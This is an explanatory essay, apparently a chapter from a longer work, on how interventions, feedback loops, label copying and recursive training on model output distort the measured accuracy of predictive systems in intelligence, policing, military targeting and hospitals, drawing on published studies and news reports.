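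A service could use its own delays in the same way. Suppose it sends a team after every warning, and fog holds the team up for a day in 30 cases. In 9 of them, the attack happens during that day. This suggests that about 30 per cent of the warnings would lead to an attack within a day if nobody acted, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 15 to 49 per cent. The true figure would be different if fog also delayed the attackers. A delay caused by a busy team is less useful, because the team may have left the less serious warnings until last.

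In a staged introduction, the service deliberately creates the comparison by introducing the system at its offices in random order. While an office waits, the system runs there, but software stores its warnings where no officer can see them. Nobody acts on these warnings, so the outcomes show how accurate they were. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) explains why the control group of a medical trial gives an unbiased measure of a model's accuracy. Without a trial, hospitals often treat every patient above a fixed risk score, which leaves no similar untreated patients for comparison.

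No service should hide a credible bomb warning to test its software. Withholding warnings during a test is acceptable only when the consequences are limited, as with forecasts of minor smuggling. For serious threats, the service can let every office see ordinary warnings, introduce the new system in stages and compare the number of attacks between offices with and without it. But attacks are rare, so a difference may be due to chance. If offices with the system had 5 attacks and an equal number without it had 10, a split at least that uneven would occur about 30 per cent of the time even if the system had no effect.

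A trial also tests only one version of a system. *Just Trial Once* (2025) uses one trial to calculate a range for the effect of later versions, assuming that a more accurate model never makes outcomes worse when the response is the same. The range can be wide if the new version raises many more alerts. In a simulation in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026), the tested rule raised alerts for 28 per cent of people and a later rule for 80 per cent, so the trial provided no direct evidence of how alerts would affect most of the people the later rule would flag.

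### How to forecast facts that the response does not change

An overseer can avoid much of this difficulty by testing claims about facts that were already settled when the warning was issued. Police at a station may stop an attack, but they can't change whether the suspects rented a van last Monday. A warning should therefore include claims of this kind, such as "There are explosives at this address", with a probability for each. If the system gives that claim a probability of 0.7 in 50 cases and searches find explosives in 34, the result is close to the expected 35, whether or not any attack followed.

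The police have to search before the suspects notice them and move the explosives. The search also tests only part of the warning, since people who own explosives may never use them. A system could be right about every address and still overestimate how many of the groups would have attacked.

The service should also record two forecasts of the attack itself, one assuming no response and one assuming the planned response. In the example of 100 warnings, the system might have forecast probabilities of 0.40 and 0.05. The 4 attacks after 80 responses match the second forecast exactly. They provide no support for the first, because a system that warned of imaginary plots and a few real ones by luck could produce the same result. The log should also cover nearby targets and later dates, in case the police only moved or delayed the attack.

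### How an accurate model can do harm

A model can remain accurate after people start using it, even if using it does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer clinic that wants to give fewer patients radiotherapy. The clinic uses a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have poor prospects, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to it. They then die sooner than they would have with treatment, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

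An army could make the same mistake. In this invented example, a model rates 100 of 200 garrisoned districts as at risk of falling to insurgents and the other 100 as safe. The last column measures discrimination, which is the chance that the model ranks a district that fell as riskier than one that held. Ties count as half, so guessing would score 0.50.

| What the army does | "At risk" districts that fall | "Safe" districts that fall | Discrimination |
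|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all garrisons as they are | 40 | 20 | 0.62 |
| Withdraws from the "at risk" districts | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Reinforces the "at risk" districts | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |

Withdrawal loses 30 more districts but improves the model's score, while reinforcement saves 20 but makes the model's predictions look like guesses. An overseer who looked only at discrimination would keep withdrawing and stop reinforcing, and more districts would be lost.

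Calibration gives a clearer signal. The model predicted that 40 of the "at risk" districts would fall, and both 70 and 20 are far from that. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after people start using it, using it has not changed any outcomes. Either decisions stayed the same, or they changed only where the action made no difference. The proof covers a simple case in which everyone or no one received the treatment before the model was used. Poor calibration after deployment doesn't show that the model caused the change, because the insurgents might have become stronger for other reasons. To test whether the model caused it, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen care-givers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other care-givers' patients.

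### Why a pilot can confirm a model that fails elsewhere

Trying a system in one region first doesn't remove the problem. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose predictions change both the sample they learn from and the wider population. It shows that, in the worst case, the predictions are self-fulfilling in the sample but self-defeating in the population. For example, drivers in San Francisco might follow a navigation app's forecasts and make them come true, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the opposite. Similarly, a border service might test a system at one crossing where smugglers keep their habits, but once the system is used everywhere, smugglers might learn what it looks for and change their routes.

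Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their result with records of 60,147 Germans who lost their jobs. Some received training because a model predicted they would stay unemployed. Within two weeks, the records of 1,816 people, or 3 per cent, had changed. The researchers calculated, with 95 per cent confidence, that the retrained model's error on the wider population would exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.30. On the scale they used, someone who always answers "50 per cent" has an error of 0.69. Of the 0.30, 0.01 came from ordinary sampling and 0.29 from the changes in the records.

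The 0.30 is an upper limit, and the real difference may be much smaller. But the result shows that a large sample does little to prevent error if people in it react to the predictions. A service can safely conclude less about cases elsewhere the more it changes the cases it studies.

### When a strike destroys the evidence

A search usually gives investigators more evidence, but a strike can destroy the evidence needed to check the judgement behind it. Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026) reported in CNN's *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* that, by 1 December 2026, US strikes on alleged drug-smuggling boats had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels. By contrast, Coast Guard crews detain the people on board a suspected boat and remove any drugs before sinking it, according to CBS News (2026).

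Those boardings provide an error rate. Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, reports that the Coast Guard found no contraband on 41 of the 212 boats it searched, or 19 per cent. The War Horse cites a memo from the service's commandant that gives a similar figure, which also applied off Venezuela. PolitiFact (2025) puts the share at 27 per cent for 2024. An empty boat isn't always a false alarm, because crews can throw their cargo overboard. CBS News' *Coast Guard recovers 1 ton of cocaine after boat crew tosses drugs* (2026) reports that one crew threw about a ton of cocaine overboard while fleeing.

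If the Coast Guard's rate of 19 per cent held for the 81 destroyed vessels, about 15 of them carried no drugs. But experts told PolitiFact that the rate might not apply to the strikes, because the public doesn't know what intelligence the military had about those boats. That intelligence could have been better or worse than the Coast Guard's.

The benefits of the strikes are even harder to check. President Trump said each one saved 25,000 lives. Drug experts told PolitiFact there is no way to know how many lives drug seizures save. Even so, the figure is implausible, because five strikes would then have saved about twice as many people as die of overdoses in the United States in a year.

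What investigators can recover after a strike depends on the claim.

| Claim behind the strike | Evidence that may survive | Evidence that the strike may destroy |
|---|---|---|
| The boat carried cocaine | Floating packages, film of the loading, survivors | The cargo |
| The men belonged to an armed group | Earlier intercepts, phone company records, relatives | Their phones, papers and own accounts |
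| The house contained weapons | Fragments in the rubble, earlier photographs | Documents and the positions of objects |
| The men were about to attack | Earlier messages, captured associates | Any chance to see what they would have done |

All of this evidence has limits. A second explosion after a strike may come from stored weapons or from a fuel tank. Relatives and survivors may know the truth but have reasons to hide it. A strike in June 2026 killed two people and left six survivors, according to CBS News' *U.S. strike on alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (2026), but many strikes leave nobody to question. Even a full confession could not prove that the people targeted would have carried out their plan.

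Before a strike, commanders can preserve some of the evidence that would otherwise be missing. They can lock a record of what the system predicts investigators would find, such as the names of the men, the number on board and the type of cargo. They can also keep the original video and intercepts, which the strike doesn't destroy.

For boats, a much better test is to board a random share of those that meet the criteria for a strike. If crews boarded 30 and found no drugs on 6, the estimated share without drugs would be 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 39 per cent. If neither a boarding nor an investigation can establish what a target was, the record should list it as "undetermined", and nobody should count the dead as combatants by default.

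## How retraining on earlier decisions makes errors grow

If an army counts unidentified dead men as fighters by default, its next targeting model may learn from those records what a fighter looks like. The new model will repeat some of the old mistakes and add its own. Whether the total number of errors grows or levels off depends on how earlier decisions enter the training data and how many of them people check.

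### Four ways a decision reaches the training data

Take a system that screens ships for weapons parts.

| Route | What happens |
|---|---|
| Copied label | The system calls a ship "suspect", nobody opens the hold, and "suspect" goes into the training file as the answer |
| Choice of cases | Inspectors open only the ships the system picked, so the file has true answers for no others (selective labels) |
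| Changed behaviour | Smugglers learn what the system looks for and change their paperwork |
| New collection | The system's reports persuade the service to watch one port more closely, which produces more material about that port |

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and sorted the loops by what the decision changes:

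- A sampling loop changes who turns up to be judged. Non-native speakers may give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, so it gets even less of their speech to learn from.
- An individual loop changes the people themselves, as when recommended news shifts a reader's opinions.
- A feature loop changes only what the system can measure about them, such as a credit score.
- An outcome loop changes the result. A lender who fears a default charges more interest, which makes default more likely.
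- A model loop changes which records reach the training file. Lenders learn about repayment only from people who got a loan.

Copied labels and the choice of cases belong to the model loop. Changed behaviour can involve any of the other four loops, and Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people adapt on purpose. New collection tasks have no category of their own, but they resemble a sampling loop. An overseer needs to know which route is causing errors because deleting copied labels, for example, won't fix errors that arise when smugglers change their habits.

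Some feedback loops reduce errors. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a news platform began by underestimating a group's interest in an item, and the error disappeared as the platform recorded what people clicked on. That loop kept adding accurate observations, which copying an earlier label never does. In another of their simulations, the platform had 1,000 users, and those who got no recommendation left. One group shrank from 504 members to 89.

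### How a reading tool can steer what a service collects

Intelligence services want software that picks out the new reports each analyst should read. Such tools usually learn from clicks, and people click on whatever is at the top of the list. Stray (2023), in *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, cites experiments with music recommendations in which initially random rankings became self-reinforcing. In the same way, a whole office of analysts could end up reading about the same topic.

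Stray argues that a second, slower loop may matter more. Analysts help decide what the service collects, and they ask for more on the subjects they have been reading about. The new reports then give the tool more to recommend on those subjects. Stray cites Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer, who compared the world to a field with more rocks than intelligence agencies can turn over. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, policymakers kept urging the agencies to look under certain rocks, and the many reports that resulted made whatever lay there seem a bigger part of the problem than it was. A recommendation tool could have the same effect without any political pressure.

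This argument relies on analogy and includes no measurements from an intelligence service. Stray proposes having people rate samples of the tool's output against analytic standards, and training the tool on those ratings as well as on clicks. That should help reduce sensational titles, but it would do less about neglected subjects, because a well-sourced report about the wrong port would still get high ratings.

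### Why patrols that follow the records can't correct them

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the problem as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded incident, and its colour shows which of two areas the incident happened in. Every day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the matching area. If they find an incident there, they add another ball of the same colour.

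Suppose a patrol finds an incident on 10 per cent of visits in both the east and the west, but the records start at 60 incidents for the east and 40 for the west. Of the next 1,000 patrols, about 600 go east and find 60 incidents, and 400 go west and find 40. The records now stand at 120 and 80, the same ratio as before. The new data seem to confirm the old, and more patrols divided in this way will never reveal that the two areas have equal rates.

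Chance shifts the split in the early days, and then the split settles. From a start of 60 and 40 records, the east's final share will be between about 50 and 69 per cent in 95 per cent of cases. From a start of 6 and 4, that range widens to between about 30 and 86 per cent, so a handful of early records can permanently fix the pattern. If the police instead chose an area by tossing a fair coin, the records would approach the true split.

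Now suppose the rates differ slightly, at 10 per cent in the east and 11 per cent in the west. Patrols should then be split 48 to 52, but Ensign and colleagues prove that in the urn model practically every patrol eventually goes west.

The proof doesn't establish how soon this happens, which depends heavily on how long the police keep their records. If patrols follow only last year's finds, the ratio of west to east grows by a tenth each year. The west's share rises from 40 per cent to 52 per cent after five years, which is about right, but then to 82 per cent after 20 years and 99 per cent after 50. If the police keep every record, old finds slow the change. Ignoring chance, it would take about 65,000 patrols to reach an even split and more than 100 trillion records for the west to reach 90 per cent. With a long archive and similar rates, the practical danger is that the old bias persists.

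The correction is to discount incidents that the police found because they had sent a patrol there. Each find enters the records with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went to the other area:

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 600 | 400 |
| Incidents found | 60 | 44 |
| Share of finds kept | 40% | 60% |
| Finds added to the records | 24 | 26.4 |

The additions split 48 to 52, as they should. The method has the same effect as weighting each violation by its chance of inspection, and it has the same weakness, since an area that gets no patrols has no discovered violations to weight. It also assumes that officers search equally well in both places. If they search harder in the east, the corrected records will still overstate the east's share of violations.

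### What the policing simulations found

Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed the effect in 2016 with the algorithm behind PredPol, software then in use in Los Angeles. They gave it Oakland's police records of drug crime and compared its predictions with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health surveys. The algorithm would have repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods. When they added the arrests that extra patrols would produce, it predicted more and more crime in those places, according to the American Mathematical Society.

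Ensign and colleagues used their urn model to simulate patrols in two of the Oakland areas. The areas had 609 and 379 recorded incidents. Their estimated true rates were 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols. When the model counted only incidents that patrols had found, the first area eventually received every patrol. Residents' reports help because they don't depend on where the police go. If reports and patrol finds carry equal weight, the paper's formula gives the first area about 60 per cent of patrols, which is much closer but still too high. The correction brought the share to the right level.

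Ensign and colleagues also ran the PredPol algorithm 300 times for a simulated year. Its predictions varied widely from run to run, but with the correction they fluctuated around the true ratio. All of these results come from simulations, which assumed that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. That is unlikely, and the researchers warn that their correction may fail if this assumption is wrong.

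Intelligence collection on a foreign country can follow the same pattern. The Iraqi sites that satellites photographed more often in 2002 seemed busier partly because there were more pictures of them. If an analyst had used that apparent activity to request even more pictures, the sites could have seemed busier still.

### How copied labels add up

A simple formula, made up for illustration, shows how copied labels can compound:

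next error = (1 − r) × g × current error + new error

Error is the share of labels that are wrong, and r is the share that somebody independently checks and corrects. The amplification, g, is the number of wrong labels a new model produces for each wrong label it learned from. New error covers fresh mistakes, such as those caused by a smuggling method no model has seen.

A model can amplify a bias in its training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, cite a set of cooking pictures of which 67 per cent were labelled "female". A model trained on the set gave that label to 84 per cent of them. A model can also reduce errors (g below 1), because random errors in the training data partly cancel out.

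Suppose g is 1.2, 5 per cent of labels are wrong at the start, and each round adds 2 per cent of new error.

| Share of labels checked | Wrong after 5 rounds | Wrong after 10 rounds | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 83% | Keeps growing |
| 10% | 19% | 40% | Keeps growing |
| 16.7% | 15% | 25% | Grows by 2 points a round |
| 30% | 9% | 11% | Levels off at 12.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | Stays at 5% |

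The break-even point is where (1 − r) × g equals 1, which here means checking 16.7 per cent of labels. With more checking than that, the error settles at the new error divided by 1 − (1 − r) × g. Checking 30 per cent of labels is enough to stop runaway growth, but the error still settles at 0.02/0.16, or 12.5 per cent, which is two and a half times its starting level.

Real checks are weaker than those in the formula. If analysts check 30 per cent of labels but catch only half the errors in them, r is effectively 15 per cent, and the error grows without limit. An analyst who clicks "accept" on the model's answer adds nothing to r. If checks leave out ships marked "clear", errors among those ships will grow as if r were zero.

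The formula is too simple in other ways. It allows the error to exceed 100 per cent. It treats g as fixed, when g probably differs between kinds of error and changes as a model learns. It also assumes that developers train each model only on the latest labels. If they keep a large stock of verified older cases, copied errors make up a smaller part of the training file. The numbers show how a threshold can arise, but a service would have to measure its own g and r to find its threshold.

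### When bias levels off

Taori and Hashimoto proved that bias can stay within a fixed limit over any number of rounds. In their setting, each round adds m examples that people labelled and k that the latest model labelled. If one round of training shifts the model's output by at most δ from the proportions in its training data, then:

total shift ≤ (m + k)/m × δ

The total shift is at most twice δ if the model labels half of the new data, and at most five times δ if it labels 80 per cent. The formula for copied labels gives a similar result when g is 1, because the error then settles at the new error divided by r. With 20 per cent checking, that is five times the new error.

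The limit holds only if people keep adding fresh labels of the same quality, δ does not grow as the data grow, and the model's labels do not affect what kinds of cases arrive. The last condition rules out adversaries who adapt.

The model must also roughly reproduce the proportions it was trained on, and a model that always picks the most likely label may not. Taori and Hashimoto imagine pictures of hospital staff in which nurses outnumber doctors two to one and nothing in the picture tells them apart. A model that picks the most likely label will label everyone a nurse, and the next training file will have too many nurses. A model that labels a random two thirds as nurses will keep the proportions stable, but it will be right about only 56 per cent of the pictures instead of 67. The most likely label would be better for a service that acts on individual labels, but the developers of its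 next model need the right proportions.

The experiments, on models of that period, had mixed results. In each of these, the latest model labelled 80 per cent of the new data:

| What Taori and Hashimoto tracked | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures labelled "dog" (true share 50%) | about 50% | 0.8 points higher after 90 rounds |
| People labelled "female" in activities where 70% were | 90% | 97% after 16 rounds |
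| Quotation marks per text, with words drawn at random by probability | 0.4 | 0.6 after 13 rounds |
| Quotation marks per text, with a search for the likeliest text | 2.5 | 5.7 after 13 rounds |

The dog classifier also became 1.6 points more accurate because its training set grew tenfold, so retraining was probably worth the small bias. The model that labelled people had a large δ from the start, and its bias grew almost as much as it could. In activities where most people were men, it shifted towards "male" in the same way. The increase in the last row exceeded the theoretical limit because such a model was not guaranteed to reproduce the proportions in its training data.

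### What happened in simulated hospitals

Copied labels are especially hard to detect when a false alarm causes the outcome it predicted. If doctors trust a wrong prediction that a patient will die, and the patient dies because they stop treatment, the hospital's records will show that the prediction was correct.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this feedback loop with about 31,000 intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. In the worst case, the simulation recorded every false alarm as a death. Without the loop, a model retrained every year did better than one not updated since 1997, but with the loop it did worse.

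In another test, the false-alarm rate started at 20 per cent and rose with each update, while discrimination stayed flat. The model rated everybody as more likely to die but still ranked patients in much the same order. An overseer who watched only discrimination would have missed the problem. The problem grew much more slowly when doctors sometimes overruled the model.

In a second study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues warn that a failing model can seem to improve because its test labels contain the same mistakes. When the false-alarm rate was high, flexible models deteriorated faster than simple ones because they could learn the wrong labels more exactly. Frequent updates did little extra harm if developers kept the old data, but much more if they discarded it.

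One of their results bears on how to use limited time for checking. Correcting a random half of the false alarms protected the model better than raising the alarm threshold until the model made half as many. A higher threshold removes only borderline mistakes and leaves the ones the model is most confident about.

Retraining on earlier decisions is riskier when the target is rare, because false alarms then far outnumber correct ones. If a training file copies every "suspect" label, almost all the ships it lists as suspect will be innocent.

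Correct warnings can spoil the data too. If doctors save a patient because of a warning, the record shows dangerous symptoms followed by recovery, and the next model learns to underestimate how dangerous those symptoms are. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with data from 130,000 patients. They later published it in a medical journal as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*.

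In Vaid and colleagues' main test, 5 per cent of correct alarms prevented a death. After one retraining, discrimination fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and the share of survivors whom the model wrongly flagged rose from 56 to 73 per cent. Performance then roughly stabilised. The drop is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths, which may not explain all of it. To represent neglect, the researchers also recorded as having died 1 per cent of the patients whom the model had correctly cleared, and these patients far outnumber the correct alarms.

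A model can also distort the data used to train a different model. Vaid and colleagues simulated a tool that predicts kidney injury, which can lead to death, and then trained a new model to predict deaths. If half the kidney tool's correct alarms prevented the injury, 185 of the 1,074 deaths disappeared from the new model's training data, and the new model wrongly flagged 46 per cent of survivors, up from 37 per cent. Dropping the affected patients or marking them in the data helped when alarms prevented few injuries, but not noticeably when they prevented many. An intelligence service with one model for smuggling and another for terrorism could face the same problem if both are trained on the same case files.

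Retraining can make a system swing between high and low risk estimates. In the earlier example, attacks followed 40 per cent of unanswered warnings and 5 per cent of those that officials acted on. A new model trained on the second group would rate such threats at 5 per cent. Officials would stand down, attacks would return to 40 per cent, and the next model would issue warnings again. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses the miscalibration that appears when a new score replaces one that people were already acting on. The problem also arises outside simulations. Scotland's health service gives family doctors a score for each patient's risk of emergency admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* lists this problem among the practical difficulties of introducing a new version, because doctors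 could already see the old scores and act on them.

### When the people being judged adapt

Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, add people who change their behavior in response to the model. In their example, a college uses a model to admit students, and applicants improve their applications just enough to get in. The model labels all of these applicants "qualified", although only some are. Those labels enter the next training set, so each new model is more lenient and the acceptance rate rises every year. But the share of applicants who are actually qualified can fall, because later applicants need less effort to get in.

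If human labels are scarce enough, the model ends up accepting everybody. In the experiments, 100 human labels for every 2,000 from the model were too few to prevent the drift. Xie and Zhang stabilised the model by having it assign labels at random according to its own probabilities, so that an applicant it gives a 70 per cent chance of being qualified gets that label 70 per cent of the time. This is the same idea as labelling a random two thirds of the hospital staff as nurses.

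A customs model could drift in the same direction. Suppose it tends to clear shipments from a well-known broker, and smugglers start to use that broker. Each smuggled load that gets through adds another "clear" label to the training data, which makes the next model more likely to clear the broker's shipments. This case is worse than the college's because smugglers change only how they look, while Xie and Zhang assume that applicants really improve. Xie and Zhang's evidence comes from proofs and from experiments on artificial and credit data, with no real applicants responding to a model.

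### What evidence there is from systems in use

Most of these results are proofs or simulations, and there is much less evidence from working systems. Adam and colleagues cite one analysis of real data, Malik's 2020 study of house-price estimates on the property website Zillow. Malik found that the estimates amplified pricing errors, and in particular that an overestimate tended to push prices up. The study used past data, so its evidence is weaker than an experiment would give.

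Retraining often helps when a model has had no influence on its own labels. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed six years of emergency-department records, and retraining every six months raised average discrimination from 0.875 to 0.893. Because these were past records, the predictions could not have changed who was admitted. The gain therefore shows how much performance a service would lose if it stopped retraining, but it doesn't measure the harm a feedback loop would cause.

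The closest thing to a field test is a study at St Michael's Hospital in Toronto, where a model called CHARTwatch has warned staff about deteriorating patients since 2020. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts through surveys and patient records. Clinicians already expected the patient to get worse in 36 cases, agreed with the alert in 30 and disagreed in 34. Their agreement was associated with what they did next.

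Colacci and colleagues then based a simulation of retraining on these observations. The setting closest to the real hospital assumed that alerts prevented deterioration in about one in ten of the patients who would otherwise have deteriorated. Each retraining reduced discrimination by less than 2 per cent, much less than Vaid and colleagues found, but the losses added up over time. Leaving out patients who had an alert and then did well seemed to reduce the damage. However, some of those patients were false alarms, so leaving them out also removes the best examples of false alarms from the training data.

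## What happens when language models are trained on earlier models' reports

The hospital models learned from records of what happened to patients, but a language model trained on an archive of reports learns from the text itself, including how often each subject comes up. If earlier models wrote much of the archive, the new model learns their tendencies and omissions too. Researchers study the resulting loss of accuracy or variety, known as model collapse, by training a series of models, each on text that the one before it wrote. They call each model a generation.

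### How rare subjects disappear

A subject can vanish from the reports even if no model writes anything false. Suppose one report in an archive of 1,000 mentions smugglers who hide parts in refrigeration units. A model learns the archive's proportions perfectly, so each report it writes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning the method. The service has it write 1,000 new reports and trains the next model on those alone. The chance that none of them mentions the method is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the next model won't learn of the method, and neither will any later one unless someone adds data from outside the loop.

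If the method survives the first round, it faces a similar risk in the next.

| Reports that mention the method at the start | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 10 | Gone after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 in 1,000 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |

Something mentioned ten times as often takes about ten times as long to be lost. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove that, in general, the time to loss is roughly proportional to the number of mentions.

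Sampling also narrows the range of numbers. Suppose the plots in the archive took an average of 60 days to prepare, with a standard deviation of 10 days, and the times follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Each model fits a normal curve to 100 preparation times by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the average and spread that make those times most probable. It then generates 100 new times for the next model. This method underestimates the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by 1 per cent on average, because it measures distances from the sample's own average, which is always at least as close to the sample as a whole as the true average is.

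expected variance after 100 generations = 0.99^100 ≈ 37% of the original

That variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 days. In the original archive, 1 in 44 plots took more than 80 days. That would now look like 1 in 2,100, even if the average had stayed at 60 days. The average would typically have drifted too, by about 8 days.

The 37 per cent is an average over many runs, and a few runs with a large variance raise it. In the median run, only about 13 per cent of the variance remains. A common correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance, stops the average from shrinking. But Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance in each run still tends to zero.

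### What the first experiments found

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. They trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on text generated by the one before. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model has to choose between at each step, so lower is better. Training on real text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations kept none of the real text, but the damage was minor when they kept 10 per cent of it.

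Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, errors increased. When they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, errors stayed level or fell. The larger amount of data explained only part of this difference. When the training set grew by the same amount but contained only model-written stories, models still got worse, though more slowly. Keeping the old data helped less with a model that generated faces. Its errors still rose slowly, and its pictures lost details such as glasses.

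A simple case shows why keeping old data helps. Suppose each model estimates an average from a batch of data, and its estimate becomes the centre of the next batch. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after ten rounds the expected squared error is 10 times that of the first estimate. If every model uses all the batches so far, each new error counts for less, and after ten rounds the expected squared error is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100, or about 1.55, times that of the first estimate. That multiple never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds follow.

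Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured how much fresh text is needed to preserve rare words. Le used a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it, and trained 12 generations of it on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

| Training text for each generation | Rare words left | Growth in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All model-written | 20% | 7.7 times |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 2.8 times |
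| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 1.6 times |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 1.3 times |
| All earlier text kept | 100% | 1.3 times |

A calculation using only word counts, like the one for the smuggling method, predicted the share of rare words left in the first four rows to within one percentage point. It was less accurate for OPT-125m, which kept 59 per cent of its rare words after ten generations of training on its own text, compared with a predicted 33 per cent. This is probably because Le restarted every generation from the same pretrained model, which could already produce many of the words. Restarting may not stop the decline altogether. *SIGMA* (2026) found a mild but steady narrowing over 50 generations that all restarted from the same base model.

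### Why keeping old reports can preserve old errors

Keeping all earlier text works well for Darwin's vocabulary, which doesn't change. An intelligence archive describes commanders who get replaced and smuggling routes that move. Le gives a formula for the share of facts that a series of models will hold correctly in the long run:

share held = φ / (1 − (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u))

Here φ is the share of facts that fresh data supply in each generation, σ is the share that copying preserves, and u is the share that change. If fresh data supply 15 per cent, copying preserves 80 per cent and nothing changes, the models hold 47 per cent of the facts. If 10 per cent of the facts change in each generation and the other shares stay the same, the models hold 39 per cent correctly and give outdated answers for roughly another 8 per cent.

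Le tested the formula on 2,000 invented facts. As the facts changed faster, accuracy fell and outdated answers became more common. Both effects were about as large as the formula predicted, except for the most frequently mentioned facts. Models that started from their predecessor's weights (the numbers set in training) retained more when the facts stayed the same, but gave more outdated answers when the facts changed.

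Someone therefore has to keep finding out what is true now. Le points out that the supply of fresh data may shrink, because people who can ask a model have less reason to find things out for themselves. An intelligence service would face this problem if its analysts began querying the archive instead of sending questions to sources.

### The dispute over small amounts of synthetic text

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion than Gerstgrasser and colleagues. In *Strong Model Collapse*, they proved that even if only 1 per cent of the training data is synthetic, adding more data may eventually stop improving a model. Their proof concerns linear regression, which fits straight-line relationships. They also found supporting evidence in small language models.

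The same theory suggests that 1 per cent synthetic data would do little damage. With very large training sets, the extra error is proportional to the square of the synthetic share. A share of 1 per cent therefore adds one ten-thousandth of the error that wholly synthetic data would add, while a share of 50 per cent adds a quarter. This result assumes that the share and quality of the synthetic data stay the same as the training set grows.

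Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, studied a learner that keeps all its data but can't tell which new labels came from its predecessor. They found that once more than half of the new labels come from the predecessor, the standard method of choosing whatever model best fits the data could stop improving. Other methods could still reach the right answer with any synthetic share below 100 per cent, but the proof doesn't account for how much computing they would need.

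Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some researchers use the term for any increase in error, others for an increase without limit, and others for the loss of rare content. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

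Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic failure is unlikely, because developers of leading models keep their real data and add to it. Two of the four also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so they are partly defending their own result, but the later work on fresh data supports their conclusion. The group also expects models to lose some rare content, though it doesn't know how much.

Their reassurance applies less well to an intelligence archive. They were discussing models trained on a large part of the web, where even an obscure subject may appear thousands of times. A new smuggling method may appear in only two or three classified reports, so a few rounds of careless retraining could remove it from the model's output.

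Average scores can hide such losses. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) used school maths problems to estimate which skills a model had mastered, and found that synthetic training data could strengthen skills the model was already good at while weakening the others. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), earlier work found that language models trained on text from earlier models could stay fluent while becoming less factually accurate, a combination that a commander would find hard to spot.

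A service can also lose information before it trains the final model. Analysts with thousands of possible warning signs often use software to select the most relevant ones first. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows that if this step relies on model-made labels, it can discard signs it would have kept with true labels. For example, it might drop a container's weight because earlier models never used it, and the final model then couldn't use the weight however well it was trained.

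### Why verification works better for mathematics than for intelligence

Developers often train models on synthetic text after checking it, and this can improve the models. Checking works especially well in mathematics and programming, because software can test every step of a formal proof or run a program to see whether it gives the right output. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, cite AlphaProof, an early success that learned from proofs such software had checked.

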